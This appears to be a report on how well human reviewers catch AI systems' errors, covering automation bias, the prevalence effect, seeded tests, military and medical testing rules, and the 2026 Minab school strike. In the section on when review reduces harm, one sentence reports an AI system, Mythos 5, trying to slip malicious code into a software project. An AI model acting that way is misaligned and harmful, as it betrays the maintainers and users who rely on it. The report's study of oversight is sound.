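One safeguard is to limit what a model can do, for example by turning off its internet access. A more common one is to have a person approve the system's recommendations. Institutions often accept a fallible system because they expect this person to catch its mistakes. To measure how many mistakes the person catches, an evaluator has to test the person and the system together. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, advise military commanders to ask what "the human-machine team as a single system" can and can't do.

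### When both miss the same case

Suppose a researcher and an AI system each check the same plan for hazards. The researcher misses 20% of them and the system misses 40%, and a hazard gets through only if both miss it. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) multiplies the two rates to get 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. Out of 1,000 hazards, 80 get through instead of the 200 the researcher would miss alone, so even a weak system helps a great deal.

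Multiplying is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that the system misses 40% of the hazards the researcher missed, just as it misses 40% of all hazards. That is unlikely if some hazards are hard for both. In this invented example, the separate miss rates are still 20% and 40%:

| | Hazards | Researcher misses | System misses | Both miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard to spot | 250 | 150 | 200 | 120 |
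| Others | 750 | 50 | 200 | 13 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 400 | 133 |

Now 13.3% of hazards get through instead of 8%, even though the errors within each row are independent. An evaluator who knows only the separate miss rates can conclude only that the rate at which both miss a hazard is between zero and 20%. At 20%, the system misses every hazard the researcher misses, so using it catches no additional hazards.

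When people search the same pictures twice, their misses are sometimes correlated and sometimes nearly independent. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, some displays contained targets that were harder to see, and people missed the same kind of target both times almost twice as often as expected by chance (12.8% against 6.8%). But Wolfe and Choi (2025) report in *Error-prone states in visual search* that when people look for a letter T among Ls, missing it once hardly changes the chance of missing it again. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) likewise describes independence as plausible for easy cases, where human mistakes are mostly random slips, but not where a person and a model share a weakness.

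Replacing the human reviewer with another program may increase the overlap between the errors the system makes and those the reviewer misses. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when one model writes code and another from the same family reviews it, the pair may miss nearly as much as either would alone.

The benefit also depends on who can overrule whom. If either the researcher or the system can raise an alarm, fewer hazards get through but there are more false alarms. If a crew may fire only when the operator and the computer both identify a missile, friendly aircraft are at less risk but more missiles get through. For example, if one misses 20% of missiles and the other independently misses 40%, the crew could not fire at 52% of them (1 − 0.8 × 0.6).

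In most workplaces, the reviewer sees the system's output first instead of searching separately. The share of cases in which a mistake gets through is then the system's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that the reviewer accepts. That second share can be measured only on cases where the system was wrong, and a good system produces few of them.

### Why people miss rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. Their volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects in pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

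One explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they learn to give up sooner when searches usually find nothing. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that they sometimes develop a habit of answering "absent" too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to lapses of attention.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months, which raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer,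 and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful in the laboratory. With only 50 cancers, the 95% interval for the clinical miss rate runs from about 18% to 45%.

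The effect may be even stronger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game simulating airport screening found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. But the result may depend on feedback. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) found that people who weren't told whether their answers were right did not reliably miss more targets when targets were rare, but raised more false alarms instead.

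If reviewers of AI outputs behave like the volunteers in the 2005 study, they will miss a larger share of a system's errors as the system improves. Suppose a developer cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%, and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 16% to 30%. Accepted errors then fall from 1.6% of cases to 0.3%, about a fivefold reduction, when they would have fallen tenfold had the miss rate stayed the same. An evaluator who had tested the reviewer on a set in which half the outputs were errors would have measured a miss rate of about 7%, and so predicted that accepted errors would fall to 0.07% of cases.

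### Automation bias

Reviewers also have to resist the system's answer when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy justifies and to discount evidence against it. It can lead reviewers to do nothing because no alarm sounded, or to follow a wrong recommendation. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

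A direct way to measure automation bias is to first record a person's judgement, then show them wrong advice and count how often a correct judgement becomes a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains that this separates the effect of the advice from mistakes the person would have made anyway. Other experiments randomly assign people to receive sound or flawed advice and compare their results.

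*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

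Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

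Both experiments used far more wrong advice than a good system would give. That made the experiments affordable, but it may have made participants more suspicious than they would be at work. Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of the wrong suggestions if only one in 1,000 were wrong.

Average accuracy can also hide a change in how people decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) finds that recommendations lowered how much evidence people required before giving a positive answer, even when their accuracy looked unchanged. Experts were better at telling cases apart, but their standards shifted just as much.

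Other trials found no effect or the opposite problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it apparently made too little use of good advice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report from those of doctors who had not. This suggests the doctors did not copy the report wholesale, but it doesn't show what doctors do when the report is wrong.

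The military evidence is more limited. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. To measure automation bias, the researchers used only images clear enough for participants to check the recommendation themselves.

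The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of these trials, and the cadets did so less often. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to how often the public changed theirs.

This is encouraging, but it may reflect skill at the task more than attitudes to AI. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. The public did barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The surveys also took place three years apart, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training explains the difference.

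Air defence has examples of both tendencies. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their software, while Kahn and colleagues say that the Vincennes crew rejected a correct identification by the Aegis system. In another account, the Vincennes crew simply misread the display.

### Patients who consult a chatbot

People who ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital have to describe the problem and judge the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do both. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in Britain written scenarios describing an illness. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control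 group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times as high. Comparing the models alone with the people using them would have shown only that some of the models' ability was lost in use. The control group shows that, on these tasks, people gained nothing from using the models.

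A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. Some correct answers were lost because the model never had the necessary facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. Users also often left the correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which only 34% were correct, and users were not much better than chance at picking the right ones. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

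The gap in naming conditions may be somewhat exaggerated. An answer counted as correct if it named any relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The participants also weren't ill, and a frightened patient might ask more questions or take in less of the system's answer.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and the models they tested are now far behind the best. Newer models may ask better questions, but neither better scores for a model working alone nor tests with simulated patients can establish that. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but its scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

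### Planting known cases in real work

Suppose a system makes one error in 1,000 cases and a reviewer checks 200 cases a day. The reviewer will see a real error about once a week, and if they accept it, nobody may ever know. An evaluator can test the reviewer by planting outputs already known to be wrong. This is called a seeded test, and Evans and colleagues used the same method to measure the radiologists' misses. At two planted errors a day, the evaluator will have planted 100 after 50 working days. If the reviewer catches 70 of them, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 60% to 79%.

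Airports have long tested screeners together with their X-ray systems through threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags. The software tells screeners when they have found an inserted image. Under European rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before resuming work if they find too few of these images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

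At one airport, screeners found 88% of the projected threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% to have a visible flaw or show an unrealistic situation, such as an object passing through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images with loose items in a tray to have such problems, but only 8% of those with bags. If screeners always catch the flawed or unrealistic images, they find only 82% of the rest ((0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66), so their miss rate on realistic images is 18% instead of 12%.

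Planting errors also raises the base rate of errors, which can change how reviewers behave. In the reviewer example, two planted errors a day raise the share of wrong outputs from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones, they should become more alert to both, so the measured catch rate is accurate while planting continues but too high once it stops. An evaluator could plant errors at several rates to measure this effect.

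The extra alertness may not extend to unfamiliar errors, so a screener who finds every projected gun might still miss a new kind of bomb. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding displays that were known to contain a T raised the overall share to 25% and improved detection in the ordinary displays. But when students had to look for either a T or an O, the benefit went mainly to whichever letter appeared more often in the added displays.

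Planted cases don't always help more than simpler measures. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve detection over having two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. A test with planted errors therefore needs correct cases too, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise score 100%.

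Evaluators also have to stop planted errors from causing harm. Evans and colleagues blocked the inserted mammograms from official interpretation. A hospital can do the same with a fake recommendation about a fictitious patient, but planting a false missile on the screen of a crew with live weapons would be reckless. That test should be run in a simulator, although the crew may then know that no real aircraft is at risk.

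### When review reduces harm

Human reviewers do still catch some of a system's errors. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even the inexperienced radiologists correctly read about a fifth of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, and the most experienced correctly read nearly half. A system acting alone would have been wrong about all of them. When Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project in July 2026, the human maintainer rejected it.

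But reviewers can also overturn correct outputs. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

If the system errs once in 1,000 cases and the reviewer corrects 70% of the errors, review reduces the number of errors only if w, the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes, is below 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. Few reviewers are that consistent. But if an uncorrected error does 50 times as much harm as a wrongful change, review reduces harm as long as w is below 3.5%. This is the strongest argument for reviewing irreversible decisions such as permanent bans, though it is weaker when wrongly overruling the system is also irreversible, as when a nurse overrules a correct alarm.

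To do better than approve by default, reviewers need enough time to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting took extra effort. A form that takes one click to approve and five minutes to refuse would probably have the same effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed evidence on time pressure itself, so a longer deadline may achieve little if the reviewer has no way to check the answer.

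Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the system. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no data link to headquarters, so it had little to check the computer's classification against. The system's own explanations are a poor substitute, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

A separate warning about doubtful answers can help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which contained planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, other models may detect planted errors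 more easily than ChatGPT's natural mistakes, because they would make some of the same mistakes themselves and the light would wrongly show green.

Finally, reviewers need the authority to refuse. The experiments provide little evidence on this, because the participants always made the final decision. But if a refusal has no effect, the pair makes the same errors as the system alone, however good the reviewer is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and requires that the system respond to the reviewer's reasons and that the outcome be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it. An institution can check part of this from its own records by counting how often reviewers refuse a recommendation and how often a manager reverses the refusal, and by checking who was right.

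## What official testing regimes check and what they miss

Armed forces and medical regulators have formal rules for testing a system before anyone relies on it. Officials wrote most of these rules for self-contained products, such as missiles and scanners, that stay the same after approval. The rules fit software less well when it draws on databases that other people maintain or when its makers replace it every few months.

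### Developmental and operational testing

The American military tests a new weapon in two main stages. In developmental testing, engineers from the manufacturer and the military office running the programme check whether the weapon meets its technical specification, and fix the faults they find. They might measure how far away a radar can detect an aircraft of a given size. In operational testing, ordinary crews use the weapon in conditions meant to resemble combat, and testers independent of the developers judge whether the crews can do their job with it. A radar can pass the first stage and fail the second because crews misread its display under pressure.

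In 1983 Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee the second stage. A major weapons programme can't go into full production until operational testing is complete and the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate. This keeps the office that wants the weapon from being the only judge of its tests. But testing prevents harm only if someone acts on the results, and exercises had exposed Patriot's identification problems before the shootdowns of 2003.

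Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, adds requirements for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once activated. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test them in realistic conditions and again after changes. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. The exceptions are weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator, and supervised systems that defend ships or bases against attacks too fast for a person to handle.

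### Software that only recommends

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive leaves out an important class of software, programs that analyse intelligence, recommend targets and rank courses of action but don't fire weapons. Policymakers have paid these programs little attention because a person still authorises each attack. According to the memo, that person chooses from a list the software has shaped, often with too little time to check it. Corrupt or outdated data can then lead to a strike on the wrong place even though a human formally approved it.

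The directive treats software that finds and ranks possible targets as a function of a semi-autonomous weapon. A planning program that passes coordinates to many different weapons can therefore fall outside that definition.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these programs, name one accountable person for each attack that involves them, keep logs that auditors can read, and have people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. The logs would be useful to an evaluator even without the other changes. The reviews would be harder to carry out. If software produces 1,000 targets in a day and a proper check takes half an hour, the checks take 500 hours, which requires about 21 analysts on duty around the clock. A large military can supply that many people, but only if it decides to before the war starts.

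### Faster adoption and a smaller test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the operational test director's office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that much of its work duplicated what the armed services already did and that the law didn't require it. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, replied that such a small office might not be able to oversee important programmes properly.

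*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the two main changes to testing in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy. The strategy requires the military to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release, and it creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring rules not set by statute. The board can't waive the law on operational testing of major weapons, but much of the testing of other software is required by internal policy rather than statute. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June, also called for deploying new models within a month. It made assurance, meaning that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful, one of its four pillars, but according to Kane and Chaudhry, it did not name an office to provide this assurance or direct money to it.

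Supporters of speed argue that delay is dangerous too. A soldier who waits two years for an approved program may spend those years using a worse one, and an adversary may not wait. According to the strategy, moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. Kane and Chaudhry agree with much of this. They call the old barriers "long overdue for removal" and think military advantage depends more on how widely a force uses a technology than on who gets it first.

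Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon removed the old checks without building the capacity to replace them. On 1 May it went from one approved supplier of advanced AI models on its most secret networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators, facilities or lawyers. It also missed its own July deadline for showing that its priority AI projects worked. They add that rushed testing can defeat the purpose of moving fast, because operators who don't know how a model fails may stop using it.

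Whether 30 days is enough depends on what has to be tested. A computer can run millions of automatic checks in that time, but realistic cases need experts to review them. Suppose ten experts each examine four of a new model's target recommendations a day for 20 working days and find no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 3/800, or about 0.4%. The campaign against Iran that began in February 2026 reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. If each strike had relied on one such recommendation, up to about 49 recommendations could have been wrong even though the test found no errors.

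### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

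The school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. Satellite images analysed by The New York Times (2026) show that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and play areas appeared on the asphalt. An image from December 2025 shows people apparently playing in the yard, according to Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), citing CNN.

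Most of what is known about how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials. In March, people briefed on the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had passed on a record that still labelled the building as military. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used it to create the target coordinates. Staff should have checked a record that old against recent images, and investigators did not yet know why nobody had.

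The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a later Los Angeles Times investigation. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to MIDB, the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it here.

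In July, three sources told CNN that MIDB and MARS had carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Senior commanders went ahead despite the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Xinhua's summary adds that Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets. Analysts short of time updated the records for targets that seemed most dangerous, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and left other records unchanged, some of them up to ten years old.

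These accounts describe two separate failures. Commanders would have learned from the analyst's note that this building had changed, but they never received it. If CNN's sources are right, the people choosing targets did receive the warnings, but the warnings were about the age of the information and did not identify the building as a school. A commander who sees the same warning on a large share of targets can easily start to treat it as routine.

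The official statements give much less detail. President Trump at first said that Iran had hit the school, then said in June that "nobody" had attacked it on purpose. The United States has said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, but as of June it had not officially admitted harming civilians, according to Airwars. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July. The Pentagon still had not released them in mid-September.

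The third account comes from a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, which reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that this was a war crime. According to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission thought that failing to update the record and to confirm that the building was a military objective went beyond negligence, because those responsible knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the missile hit the building it was aimed at. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

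Trump's remark and the mission's finding about the aim of the missile can both be true, because officers could have deliberately attacked the building while believing it belonged to the navy base. The disagreement is over how much they knew about the risk, and the warnings that CNN's sources describe would be important evidence of that.

### Whether AI contributed

The military planned much of the campaign with Palantir's Maven Smart System, a program that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets and weapons. Maven uses Anthropic's Claude. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Maven and Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times describes a smaller role for Claude, which it says helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

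Officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame for the deadly strike on a school in Iran and thought it unlikely. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, makes this case most fully. Former military officials told him that a fixed site like the base would have been on a target list that people had compiled over decades, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. He argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since a simple internet search could have found the school.

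Albergotti's sources also said that in the last day or two before a strike, human reviewers are supposed to look over each target and, if something seems odd, ask for image analysis software to compare old and new satellite pictures. The software could have detected the fence and the new entrances, but only if a reviewer had already become suspicious, and a reviewer looking at an outdated record had little reason to.

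Critics mostly object to the pace of targeting. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. If Maven allowed staff to prepare many more strikes in a day, they could have had less time to check each one, even if Maven had nothing to do with the false record. Automation bias could have made this worse.

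The public evidence supports the officials' account of where the error came from, because the false label was already in a human-maintained database years before the war. But this doesn't settle whether Maven ranked the site, displayed the old label without its warning, or sped up the work so much that nobody looked again. Maven's logs might show this. CNN's sources said the analysts lacked time, which is consistent with the critics' argument, though those sources blamed pressure from senior officials.

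Maven's general accuracy is also not a good reason to blame it. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. Those figures are now old, and they measure object recognition. A program that recognised every tank and launcher in a photograph could still have passed on a false label for a school.

### A test that could have found the fault

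Most of the parts seem to have worked as their designers intended. The analyst's tool stored the note, the database returned the record it held with a warning about its age, and the missile hit the coordinates it was given. Each part would probably have passed a developmental test on its own, because the fault lay in the missing link between two of them and in what people did with the warning.

An operational test of Maven might have missed it too. Testers often need to know the right answers in advance, so they tend to use prepared targets with accurate records. Staff who trust every record do well in such a test.

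A seeded test of the whole process would have had a much better chance of revealing the problem. Evaluators could take a copy of the target database and add 50 former military buildings that now house schools, clinics or homes. They would put evidence of each change where it would normally be found, such as in a recent satellite picture, a business listing or a note in a separate tool. Staff would then prepare a target list at wartime speed, with no weapon connected, and the evaluators would count how many of the 50 were on the final list. If 20 were, the miss rate would be 40%, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 55%. That range is wide, but even its low end would show that the process was unsafe.

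The same test could help with the dispute about AI. Evaluators could randomly assign teams to work with or without Maven, and to prepare 100 or 1,000 targets a day. If teams overlooked more schools at the faster pace, but did equally well with and without Maven at the same pace, the problem would be speed, and any harm from Maven would come from making that speed possible.

A simpler audit might have been enough. If one record in 200 on the target list describes a building that civilians now use, comparing 300 randomly chosen records with recent images would have a 78% chance of finding at least one such record. The databases already marked many records as overdue for an update, so the military could have counted these before the war without sampling, and refused to use any that nobody had rechecked.

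Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public maps, according to The Decoder. If the software flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, staff would have 50 to examine, which would take 25 hours at half an hour each. Unlike the image comparison that Albergotti describes, this check wouldn't depend on someone becoming suspicious first. It would still miss places that aren't on public maps, so it would need its own seeded test.

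Failures of this kind had happened before. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to select a target in Belgrade, and an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy there, killing three people. Planners had assumed that the agency had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were overstretched.

### How American regulators clear medical AI

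Medical regulation has the advantage of an outside authority that neither makes nor uses the devices it reviews. In the United States, a company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device. High-risk devices need an application that usually includes clinical studies. Most AI devices take an easier route called 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A program that marks possible tumours on scans might qualify by performing about as well as an older program on a set of stored scans.

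Testing a tumour-detection program on a set of scans resembles developmental testing. It measures whether the program finds tumours in those scans, but it may not involve doctors using the program at work or show whether patients do better. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, a 2024 study in Nature Medicine, examined 521 authorisations. It found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43%), and only 22 devices had been through a randomised trial.

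*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined recalls among 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had not gone through a clinical trial.

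The recall data make early faults look common, but they are weaker evidence that missing trials caused those faults. Most AI devices lack clinical trials, so most recalled devices would lack them even if trials made no difference. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault. Users are likely to find more faults in a program that thousands of hospitals use than in one that hardly anyone has bought, and a device may have no recalls because nobody checked it.

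Rosen and Anderson-Samways read Directive 3000.09 as exempting software that advises, and American medical device law has a similar exemption. Since 2016, some programs that give recommendations to health professionals have not counted as medical devices. The medical exemption doesn't cover programs that analyse medical images, and it applies only if the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. But a program can formally meet this condition by displaying its reasons, even if the professional never has time to read them.

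### Changes and monitoring after clearance

A company that improves a cleared device may have to apply again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, American law has let companies get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test each one, and what risks they bring. For example, a company might plan to retrain its tumour-detection program on images from new scanners, and release the result only if sensitivity stays above 90% on a fixed set of scans. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application.

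This handles changing software better than freezing it or approving every version from scratch. Unlike the Pentagon's 30-day target, it requires the company to state what would count as failure before it has a new version it wants to release. But the plan covers only changes the company makes. If a hospital buys new laboratory equipment or starts seeing a different kind of patient, the device can become less accurate without any change to its software. Minab had a similar problem, because the record wasn't updated when the building changed.

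Once a medical device is on sale, its manufacturer must generally report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals must report such deaths within ten working days. These rules suit obvious failures, such as a pump that stops or a battery that catches fire, but if a program and a doctor both miss a tumour, nobody may realise for a year that there is anything to report. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) examined the FDA's database of such reports for about 950 AI devices and found it inadequate for judging their safety. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how companies and hospitals should measure the performance of AI devices in real use, which suggests that it had not settled on a method.

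The manufacturer also has little of the data it would need to find out what happened to patients. The hospital holds their records, another hospital may have treated them later, and a government office holds the death certificates. Each may have good reasons, including privacy, for not sharing what it holds. A regulator can order a company to monitor its device, but the order achieves little if the company can't get this data.

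### The European Union's monitoring duties

The text of the European Union's AI Act requires more. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems must follow a written plan to actively collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Where relevant, they must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems, which is one source of faults that tests of separate parts miss. They must report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. Organisations that use the systems must also monitor them and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

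These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, but not content moderation, which has its own rules under the Digital Services Act. The Act doesn't apply to military systems. The 15-day limit for reporting serious incidents starts when the company becomes aware of an incident, so it doesn't help with errors that nobody has discovered. Users of a system may supply outcome data to the company that made it, but the company can't analyse those outcomes if it doesn't receive the data.

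| | American weapons | American medical devices | High-risk AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main check before use | Developmental and operational tests | FDA review, often by comparison with an existing device | Assessment against the Act's requirements, usually by the supplier |
| Changes after approval | New tests after changes to autonomous weapons | No new application if an approved plan covers the change | No new assessment if the supplier described the change in advance |
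| Who holds the outcome data | The military, which can classify them | Mostly hospitals and public registries | Mostly the organisations using the system |

### Reassessing a system after every use

In 2025, the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik proposed a remedy for military AI that he calls iterative assessment. Armed forces would keep reassessing a system as they use it, rather than approving it once before deployment, and would use the results to decide whether and how to use it next. For example, a unit might restrict a program to open country after it performs badly in towns, and lift the restriction once a new version has done better.

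The proposal addresses two of the problems in these regimes well. It assesses systems in actual use rather than under test conditions that may be unrealistic, and it routinely reassesses them when the version or surroundings change. It also assesses the whole process, including the databases and the people, because a wrong strike counts as a failure whichever part caused it. A single test before deployment seems unlikely to be enough for a system that changes every month.

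But iterative assessment starts only after the first use, and the strike on the school happened on the first day. It can make a second such error less likely, but it can't replace a seeded test before deployment when a single error may kill more than 150 people.

Even that depends on how fast the results arrive. The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day, so if investigators took a week to establish what each strike had hit, the military would have carried out about 2,400 more before learning from the first. To benefit from the assessments, a commander would have to slow down or limit the early strikes to targets with recent intelligence.

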